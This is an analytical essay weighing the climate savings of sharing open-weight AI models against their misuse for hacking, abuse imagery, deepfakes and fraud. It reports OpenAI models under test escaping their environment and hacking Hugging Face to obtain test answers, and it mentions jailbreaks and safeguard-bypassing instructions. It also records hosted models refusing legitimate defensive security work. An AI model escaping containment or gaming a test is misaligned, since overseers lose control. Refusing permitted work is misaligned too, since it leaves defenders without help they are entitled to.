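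The tests also make the gap look wider than it would to a criminal. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to work on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals. A slightly weaker model can be more useful to a criminal if the stronger one refuses the work.

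Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for each one with Opus 4.5. Defenders searching their own software can also use the cheaper models.

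### Biology

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and much of it concerns which questions models will answer. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how well the safeguards work, not how accurate the model is on biology.

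Open models were already close to closed ones in knowledge in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. On questions about laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about equally well, so OpenAI's release added little to what was already available. The gap may be small partly because the test was too easy to distinguish the best models, which scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

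SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A good score on such a test doesn't mean that a model would enable someone to make a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need. That evidence is out of date, because the studies used models far weaker than the ones people can now download. Kapoor and colleagues also say that information may not be the main obstacle, which still holds, since laboratory work takes materials and skill.

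### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. While only a closed model has a particular ability, its provider can offer the model first to people who protect important software, and can monitor other users for misuse. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had somewhat under five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public.

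After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. Until they do, the fix can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so a repair is often visible before the update reaches users. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such repairs from six Firefox releases, and for each it built an exploit that worked after a single click. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Defenders who use their head start to publish thousands of fixes therefore also need to get them to users quickly.

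The value of the head start depends on who is defending. A browser maker can update most copies within days. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. But Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. Both can be right, because a shared defence protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed it.

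Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the lag ever prevented a disaster. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, it would have looked like existing trouble speeding up rather than a step change. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but is less comfortable with it after a wave of vulnerability disclosures in October. He points out that a Firefox exploit is one stage of an attack, and that the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

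Even if Lambert is right, a delay has some value, because it spreads the same repairs over more months. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one of them will match the best closed models of October 2026 in about April or May 2027. This projection rests on a handful of releases, and one unusually good model could bring the date forward, as GLM-5.3 did for exploits.

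## What is known about actual misuse and defensive use

Evidence of how criminals have used open models is much more limited than test evidence of how they could use them. The best evidence is on sexual images, because investigators can examine the images and sometimes the models that made them. The evidence on fraud and malware consists of a few cases, and no biological attack appears to have been publicly traced to an open model.

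### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material. These are its counts of realistic AI-generated files, from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing such files | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
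| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 |

(The 2024 totals come from subtracting the 2025 figures from a two-year total of 15,036.)

The total rose by about a seventh. All of the growth was in video, while still images fell by about a third. Trained analysts assess each file, so there is little doubt about what the files show, but the trend is less certain. The IWF notes that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A single large forum could add thousands of files. Even so, the rise in videos is probably real, because realistic AI video was new.

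AI-generated files made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* figures for 2025. But 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos that analysts saw.

Offenders mostly prefer open models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). On dark-web forums, analysts saw members warn each other against hosted image generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban people who use them. The members fear that a provider keeps records that could identify them, so they want models that no provider monitors. In December 2025, analysts found 202 separate models on one forum, some trained to depict known victims, and nobody can withdraw those files.

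This evidence comes from watching forums, not from tracing each image to a model, and offenders often remove the data that would identify the software. The forums also attract people who care about anonymity and have some technical skill. Other people use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, or chatbots they find through social media advertisements. These services may run on open or closed models, and users usually can't tell which.

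The timing of releases is consistent with the claim that open models contributed to misuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image generators in 2021–2022 as a step change that let people without technical expertise misuse the technology. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation thinks they may have contributed to that year's rise in AI-generated abuse videos. Neither observation separates the effect of open release from that of better technology, which closed models also had.

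Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. A British image-removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The children only suspected that the images were fake, and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

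### Deepfakes of adults

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models fine-tuned to make deepfakes, or realistic fake images, of a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded all these models a total of about 15 million times since November 2022.

They also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two popular open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of the about 2,000 that depicted real people, 96% targeted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented. Many of the models had tags or descriptions suggesting sexual use, although Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people.

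These are open models, and openness mattered because their makers had to alter the weights. The makers also needed very little compute of their own, because the developers of the base models had already supplied nearly all the rest. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning could take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. At that rate, all 35,000 models would have taken about 8,750 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of what Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

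The study also has rare evidence on what a single release adds to misuse. People began making deepfake models at a faster rate after Flux came out in August 2024, even though Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years. The older model was evidently not a perfect substitute. But fine-tuning was getting easier in the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to Flux.

Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads, not images or victims. One download may lead to thousands of fakes or to none. They could not see models that people share privately, and for ethical reasons they generated no images themselves.

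Such models have proved hard to withdraw. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### LAION-5B: one dataset, many models

A shared dataset can pass a fault to every model trained on it. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

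In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that the list included child sexual abuse images. He picked out entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe and compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, without looking at the images himself. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected entries made up only about one in 1.8 million in the dataset, but fingerprints only catch images that investigators have already catalogued.

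LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. Anyone who still had the original dataset could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if they lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published that version, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users had kept theirs. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the base model was still getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of their study.

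Repairing such a model properly means retraining it, which uses up the compute that sharing was supposed to save. According to Stable Diffusion's model card, the original training took 150,000 GPU-hours and emitted 11 tonnes of CO2. Repeating that run once would add little to emissions, but retraining every affected model and then redoing the fine-tuning of each derivative would add much more, and few people who make derivatives would bother.

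It is unclear how much harm the abuse images in LAION-5B did through the models trained on it. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly. But the IWF points out that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about sexual activity from separate, legal images. Stable Diffusion would very likely have been open to this misuse even with a clean dataset. The victims' separate complaint is that developers all over the world were downloading images of their abuse.

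Publication also let Thiel search LAION-5B and find the fault. Outsiders cannot search a company's private dataset, so closed image generators may have the same problem without anyone knowing.

### Fraud and malware

For fraud and malware there are individual cases, and in most of them openness mattered less than it first seems.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that attackers had emailed to government officials. It used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. This is good evidence that serious attackers have used an open model. But LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. A closed model could probably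 have written the same commands.

A month later the security company ESET announced what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, a program that ran OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b model on a local computer. Researchers at New York University had written it as an experiment, and it had attacked nobody. If criminals had used it, it would have been a much better example of openness helping them, because no provider could have stopped it.

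Criminals also buy ready-made chatbots that will help with scam messages and malicious code. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under the name WormGPT. One used Mistral's open Mixtral model, and the other used xAI's hosted Grok with instructions that bypassed its safeguards. Scam victims rarely know whether an AI wrote the message, let alone which one, so there is no reliable estimate of how much fraud depends on open models.

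Attackers have also abused the sites that distribute open models. In May 2026 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI project and installed a program for stealing passwords. It had about 244,000 downloads, according to *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog AI Shield Daily, but that figure doesn't show how many computers were infected. The attackers exploited people's trust in a popular site, as others have done with ordinary software, and did not need an AI model.

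### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology still comes from tests. The Next Web reports that SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. This shows that its safeguards would do little to prevent misuse, but not that anyone has used the model to do harm.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Suppose strong open models have been available for two years and attacks with their help occur at random at a constant average rate. If that rate were 1.5 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Two years without an attack is therefore evidence against frequent attacks, but not against one every few years, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Attempts that failed, or that the police stopped early, might also never become public.

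### Misuse of closed models

People misuse closed models too, sometimes on a larger scale. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days on the social network X. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can block misuse, but it has to choose to do so. xAI kept Grok's image generator on its own servers and could have blocked the requests for these images from the start.

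Safeguards also fail when a provider tries to make them work. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies can at least repair those models, as The Next Web points out.

Counting published cases would overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones, because the record of misuse is most complete for models that someone still controls. Anthropic knew about the Chinese group because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's servers. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the victims might never have learned that AI was involved.

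### What polls of the public can detect

Surveys can detect harm regardless of which model caused it. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Falkman Olsson and Edelman, 2026) compared two polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. It found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a powerful closed model from Anthropic.

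Polls can count scams that official statistics miss, because most victims never contact the authorities. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), only 28% of scam victims had told state or local authorities, and 15% had told federal law enforcement. Scams are also common enough for a poll to measure. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% of US adults had lost money to a scam at some point, including those who later got it back.

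But a poll can miss a rise that affects millions of people. If a share p of adults report an incident in each of two polls with n respondents, the difference between the polls has to exceed roughly this amount to be statistically significant:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The table assumes that 10% of adults report an incident, and that the United States has 267 million adults.

| People in each poll | Smallest significant change | Equivalent number of adults |
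|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 percentage points | 7.0 million |
| 2,000 | 1.9 percentage points | 5.0 million |
| 5,000 | 1.2 percentage points | 3.1 million |

The true thresholds are higher, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which adds uncertainty. Consumer Reports gives a margin of 1.91 points for its 4,682 respondents, about a third larger than it would be for a simple random sample of that size.

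The Epoch AI and Ipsos polls also leave out many harms by design. They cover only adults in one country, so they miss children, and they miss attacks on hospitals, companies and governments unless individuals notice the effects. Victims of data theft may not find out for years. The polls would also show little sign of a rare disaster before it happened.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking at the time, only around the end of August, so criminals had a few weeks at most to use it before the September poll. The two polls are decent evidence that AI did not cause a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary Americans that summer, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of GLM-5.3's release.

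Security companies' figures look more alarming. Gen Digital's *Threat Intelligence, January to June 2026* (2026) reports 94.5% more data-breach events than in the previous six months. Both findings can be true, because most of Gen Digital's period came before the first poll and one breach can affect millions of people or very few. Gen Digital sells protection against such attacks, and its report does not link the increase to open models.

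### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented defensive use of an open model followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased OpenAI model carried out the break-in. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had turned down the safeguards that would normally make them refuse. The models escaped from the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in on 11 July by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

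To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's security team first sent records of the attack to closed models, including Claude. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents took hours, rather than the usual days, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials.

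The main facts are solid, since OpenAI has confirmed its part. Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and it has a commercial interest in open models. But its account is fairly restrained, and the company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Using an open model helped Hugging Face in two ways. GLM-5.2 did the work without refusing, and the records, which included live passwords and keys, never left the company's servers. A hosted model could also have done the work without refusing if Hugging Face had arranged access in advance. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions, which Hugging Face joined after the breach. Keeping the records in-house is harder with a hosted model, because the customer has to send the data to someone else.

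Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open models. Such a ban might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2, and it would not have prevented this attack, which came from closed models being tested at an American company.

Andrew Ng, who founded the company that publishes The Batch, describes a smaller case in which his team wanted to check its own open-source program for security flaws. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused, so the team finished the job with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng campaigns for open models and doesn't say how many flaws the team found. Such refusals may also be temporary. Anthropic says its later Claude Opus 5 allows users to scan code for flaws and restricts only work that looks like an attack.

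### Whether open models favour attackers or defenders

Clem Delangue argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more, because defenders can copy each other's tools for free, while attackers have to find a new method once a defence works. Copying is easiest when the tools are open. Cisco, for example, has released open models called Antares that look for flaws in code.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. According to The Next Web, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face can also help attackers. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the same test.

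The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue's argument. GLM-5.2 helped a company with skilled staff and its own servers investigate an attack that was already over, and there is no sign yet that the analysis protected anyone else. Most hospitals could not have done the same at short notice.

Closed models have also helped defenders a good deal. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious software flaws that major organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun using their best models to find flaws in important software. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws were found by AI or how many attacks the repairs prevented, but it suggests that defenders can gain a lot from models whose weights aren't published.

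I think Papadatos has the stronger argument when it comes to the most dangerous abilities, provided that defenders can get vetted access to closed models.

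## Comparing the climate benefit with the misuse risk

Avoiding a training run saves tonnes of CO2, while misuse harms people's finances, safety or dignity. Comparing them requires a common unit, and economists usually choose money. They have spent decades putting a price on emissions, but nobody has done the same for the misuse of AI models.

### The price of a tonne of CO2

The social cost of carbon is the net harm, in money, that one extra tonne of CO2 does over all the years it affects the climate. It covers lost harvests, illness, flood damage and much else. Avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents that harm, so the figure is also the value of a tonne saved.

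The best-known recent estimate, $190, comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes a four-step calculation. Researchers first project population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300. They then use a climate model to estimate how much extra warming a little more CO2 would cause. Damage functions convert that warming into a financial loss for each future year, and EPA averages the results of three of them. Finally, discounting converts these losses into a single sum in today's money.

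Discounting makes a large difference because much of the harm lies far in the future. At a constant rate r, a loss of D dollars in t years counts today as:

D ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

A loss of $100 in a century counts as $22.56 at a rate of 1.5%, $13.80 at 2%, $8.46 at 2.5% and 12 cents at 7%. EPA takes its rates from the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is impatience, the extra weight people give to the present just because it comes first, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. EPA's rates decline over time, but its estimates still depend heavily on the starting rate. For a tonne emitted in 2020, EPA gives $340 at a starting rate of 1.5%, $190 at 2% and $120 at 2.5%.

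The $190 is in 2020 dollars and applies to emissions in 2020. EPA's figure for 2030 is $230, so a tonne emitted in 2026 would cost about $214, and inflation would add perhaps a quarter to that. The calculations below keep $190 because people usually quote it and other estimates differ from it by far more than these adjustments do.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | Value of 8,930 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
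| EPA, 2019 rule on power plants | 1–8 | $9,000–71,000 |
| Published estimates, median (Moore and colleagues) | 39 | $0.35 million |
| Published estimates, mean (Tol) | about 109 | $1.0 million |
| Published estimates, mean (Moore and colleagues) | 132 | $1.2 million |
| EPA, 2023 | 190 (120–340) | $1.7 million (1.1–3.0) |
| Reweighted mean (Moore and colleagues) | 283 (32–874) | $2.5 million (0.3–7.8) |
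| Bilal and Känzig | over 1,200 | over $10.7 million |

(The estimates use dollars of different years, so small differences between them mean little. The last column uses the emissions that Meta reports for training Llama 3.1 405B.)

The 2019 figures are so low for two reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), EPA at that time counted only harm inside the United States, and it used discount rates of 3% and 7%. A domestic figure is a poor fit for open models, whose users and victims live all over the world, and a comparison that uses one should also count only American victims of misuse.

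*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The mean estimate is more than three times the median because a few estimates are very high. Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind those studies, who thought the published figures were too low, mainly because the models leave out some kinds of damage and discount the future too heavily. Reweighting the estimates to match these researchers' views raised the mean from $132 to $283.

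In *Meta-emulation*, Tol (2025) objects that they left out books, reports and many older and newer papers, and that some of the groups they compare are too small. Tol's database has 14,152 estimates, with a mean of about $400 per tonne of carbon, or $109 per tonne of CO2, since carbon makes up 12/44 of the weight of CO2. Tol agrees that the literature is biased downwards, but by much less, about $8 per tonne of CO2 at the median and $38 at the 95th percentile. Impatience, measured by ρ, is one of the main reasons estimates differ. In Tol's data, raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the median by $18 per tonne of CO2.

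Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, disagree with most earlier work about how much damage warming does. They found that 1°C of warming lowers world output by over 20% in the long run. Earlier studies compared countries' economies with local temperatures, while Bilal and Känzig used natural swings in global temperature, which correlate much more closely with extreme weather. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026, so it deserves to be taken seriously, but it is still an outlier.

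EPA thinks its figure is probably too low because its models leave out most damage from extreme weather and from tipping points.

### What became of the official figure

The US government no longer uses the $190 figure. On 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained common federal estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies they would have "few to none" occasions to put a money value on emissions (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

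EPA soon followed it. When the agency proposed repealing limits on power-plant emissions in June, it put no value on the resulting climate damage, according to Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the administration also revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health, on which federal climate rules depend. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges. The social cost of carbon still appears in policy outside the federal government. A state governor's new energy plan included language about it in October 2026, according to Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*.

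Clark argues mainly that the uncertainties are too great, and that weighing very uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs misleads the public. Some of the uncertainties he lists are real, such as future economic growth and the right discount rate, but he also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists settled long ago. Leaving out the price doesn't avoid the problem, because a cost-benefit analysis without a price for carbon treats the damage as zero. A federal court ruled in 2008 that the value of cutting emissions is "certainly not zero". Although the withdrawal binds federal agencies, it doesn't give anyone else a good reason to use a lower figure.

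Clark's argument also applies differently here, because carbon is more concrete than misuse risk. Apart from the 2019 figures, the estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 30, while two well-informed people could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much one model release raises the chance of a major cyberattack.

### What an avoided run is worth

At $190 a tonne, avoiding one run the size of Llama 3.1 405B prevents about $1.7 million of climate damage:

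8,930 × $190 = $1,696,700

Avoiding a hundred such runs would be worth about $170 million, but a saving that large is hard to imagine, because the runs would emit 893,000 tonnes. That is about 15 times the 60,000 tonnes that Wang and colleagues estimate for training every popular model on Hugging Face. Avoiding all 60,000 tonnes would be worth $11.4 million, and avoiding one run the size of DeepSeek-V3, at 548 tonnes, would be worth about $104,000.

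The computing costs far more than the climate damage it causes. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The climate damage is less than 3% of that cost. The two would be equal if each tonne of CO2 caused about $6,900 in damage, nearly six times Bilal and Känzig's figure.

A company that could reuse a model would therefore save $62 million by doing so, apart from any climate benefit. A company that trains its own model anyway must value independence, language coverage or secrecy at more than that. A charge of $190 per tonne of emissions would add less than 3% to its costs and would rarely change its decision.

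Avoiding a training run also saves water. Raza and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B consumed 40–88 million litres for cooling and generating electricity. At an assumed $2 per thousand litres, that water is worth $80,000–176,000, which hardly changes the total, although it would be worth more where water is scarce.

### The break-even probability

With a price on emissions, the comparison takes one line of algebra. Let N be the number of runs a release avoids, E the emissions of each run and S the social cost of carbon. The climate benefit is N × E × S. Suppose the release also raises the probability of some harm by Δp, and that the harm would cost H. The expected cost is Δp × H, and the two are equal when:

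Δp = (N × E × S) ÷ H

For one avoided run and a harm of $1 billion, the break-even increase in the probability of that harm is $1.7 million ÷ $1 billion, or about one in 590 (0.17 percentage points). If the release raises the probability by more than this, the expected cost of misuse exceeds the climate benefit.

The next table varies the inputs. It assumes that each avoided run would have emitted 8,930 tonnes, that the release causes no extra computing, that the harm happens at most once, and that a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. The numbers of runs and the sizes of harm are illustrations, not estimates. The carbon prices are Moore and colleagues' median, EPA's figure, and Bilal and Känzig's.

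| Runs avoided | Carbon price | Climate benefit | Break-even, $100 million harm | Break-even, $1 billion harm | Break-even, $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39 | $0.35 million | 0.35% | 0.035% | 0.00035% |
| 1 | $190 | $1.7 million | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.0017% |
| 1 | $1,200 | $10.7 million | 11% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 10 | $190 | $17 million | 17% | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| 100 | $190 | $170 million | over 100% | 17% | 0.17% |
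| 100 | $1,200 | $1.07 billion | over 100% | over 100% | 1.1% |

("Over 100%" means that the climate benefit would be larger even if the harm were certain.)

The carbon price is disputed, but it affects the break-even probability less than the size of the harm does. Raising the carbon price from $39 to $1,200 raises the break-even probability by a factor of 30, while increasing the harm from $100 million to $100 billion lowers it by a factor of 1,000. The number of avoided runs, N, matters about as much as the carbon price, and may well be below one for a single release. If a release has a 10% chance of avoiding one run, N is 0.1, and the break-even probability for a $1 billion harm falls to 0.017%.

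The climate benefit is larger if it includes the emissions from experiments. The whole Olmo 3 project emitted 6.6 times as much as its final runs. At that ratio, avoiding one project of Llama's size would be worth $11 million, and the break-even probability would be 1.1%. Any extra use of AI that results from the release reduces the benefit. If that use emits more than the release saves, no break-even probability exists, because the climate effect also counts against the release.

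Many kinds of misuse do a small amount of harm to each of many people, so counting incidents is easier than estimating a probability. If an average scam costs its victim $1,000 (another assumption), one avoided run offsets 1,700 additional scams over the life of the model. Polls can miss an increase of millions of victims, so no existing survey could show whether a release causes more or fewer additional scams than this break-even number.

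Test results roughly show where different models fall. A small model that sorts text adds almost nothing to the chance of a billion-dollar attack, but its climate benefit is also tiny. A mid-sized language model that performs no better than several existing ones adds little risk and avoids few training runs, because people can already use the others. For a model like GLM-5.3, which can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, an increase of one in 590 in the chance of such an attack seems quite plausible, though nobody has measured it. In that case, the climate benefit alone is a weak argument for release.

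### Rare disasters and decisions that cannot be undone

Using a single size of harm hides the worst cases. Suppose a release adds a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion harm and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion harm, such as an engineered pandemic. The expected costs are $1 million and $10 million, so the rarer event accounts for ten-elevenths of the total. The result would depend almost entirely on a guess about that event's probability, because no test could distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred million.

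People who favour open release can reply that the same reasoning would forbid nearly everything. A microbiology textbook also has some tiny chance of helping a terrorist, and someone could always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the book's benefits. This reply is good when nobody can explain how a model would contribute to a disaster, but much weaker when tests show that the model can perform a dangerous step that attackers could not previously perform without supervision.

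Climate damage has extreme cases too. Moore and colleagues found that published estimates of the damage have such a heavy tail that their variance appears to be infinite, so a few extreme values dominate any measure of spread. The EPA deals with this by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance. A consistent comparison must treat misuse similarly. The extra weight would matter more for misuse, because a single attack could be a catastrophe, whereas avoiding one run removes a tiny share of the world's emissions.

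The break-even formula also treats releasing a model and withholding it as equally final. Only the decision to withhold can be reversed, as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recognises, so waiting has a value that the formula leaves out. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department.)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous enough to cause $1 billion of harm if released, and six months of testing would reveal whether it is. Testing then prevents $10 million of expected harm. If the one avoided run was equally likely to happen at any time in the next two years, a six-month delay loses a quarter of the climate benefit, or about $0.4 million. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, but a developer can make up for the lost saving by cutting emissions elsewhere. The developer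 has no comparable remedy once criminals have copied the weights.

In this example, the climate benefit alone is too small to justify skipping useful tests. But a delay also keeps researchers and companies from using the model, and that use may be worth far more than $0.4 million, so waiting may not be right for every developer.

### Who gains, who loses and what has a price

The climate benefit of one avoided run is worth about two hundredths of a cent per person alive, spread over several centuries. The harm from misuse falls on particular people and institutions, such as a pensioner who loses her savings or a hospital that cannot open its records. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a policy as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The people who benefit from a slightly cooler climate will not compensate scam victims.

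Economists can allow for this in part by giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. Moore and colleagues found that such weights more than double the social cost of carbon on average, because warming hurts poor people most. An analyst could weight the losses of fraud victims in the same way. The weights would raise both the estimated climate benefit and the estimated harm from misuse, and which rises more depends on who the victims are. They would still not show that it is fair to impose a loss on one person to benefit others.

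Child sexual abuse is a harder case. If an analyst priced the abuse of one child at $1 million, the benefit of one avoided training run would exceed the harm of one more victim by $700,000 under the formula. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and a higher price would not make it acceptable.

Defenders of a common scale can point out that governments already put prices on death. An agency values a safer road by what people will pay to reduce a small risk to their own lives, and EPA's estimates of climate damage also rest on willingness to pay. Without such prices, officials would still trade lives against money, but inconsistently and without saying so.

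That is a reasonable defence for small risks that a large population shares. It doesn't extend well to abuse, in which one person deliberately wrongs another. A child has not accepted a small risk of abuse in exchange for cheaper AI, and no market or survey shows a price at which a child would. It makes more sense to treat preventing such abuse as a duty that the developer has regardless of the climate benefit. The developer would still have to ask what a particular release adds to the risk and which precautions would work, but would not count lower emissions as compensation for abuse.

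Comparing benefits and harms in money is still useful for harms that people already measure that way, such as fraud, ransomware and damage to computer systems. It can also show that a claimed benefit is small. Avoiding a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3 has a climate value of $104,000, which is minor in a decision that affects millions of users, and we can see this without putting a price on abuse.

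### Benefits that the comparison leaves out

Comparing only the climate benefit with all misuse is unfair to open release, because people publish models mostly for other reasons. If a million people each got $1.70 of value from a free model, their gain would equal the climate benefit of one avoided run of Llama's size. Adding the $62 million saved on computing to the $1.7 million climate benefit raises the break-even value for a $1 billion harm from 0.17% to 6.3%. This involves no double counting, because rental prices include electricity but not climate damage. The gains from research, competition and privacy would raise the break-even value further.

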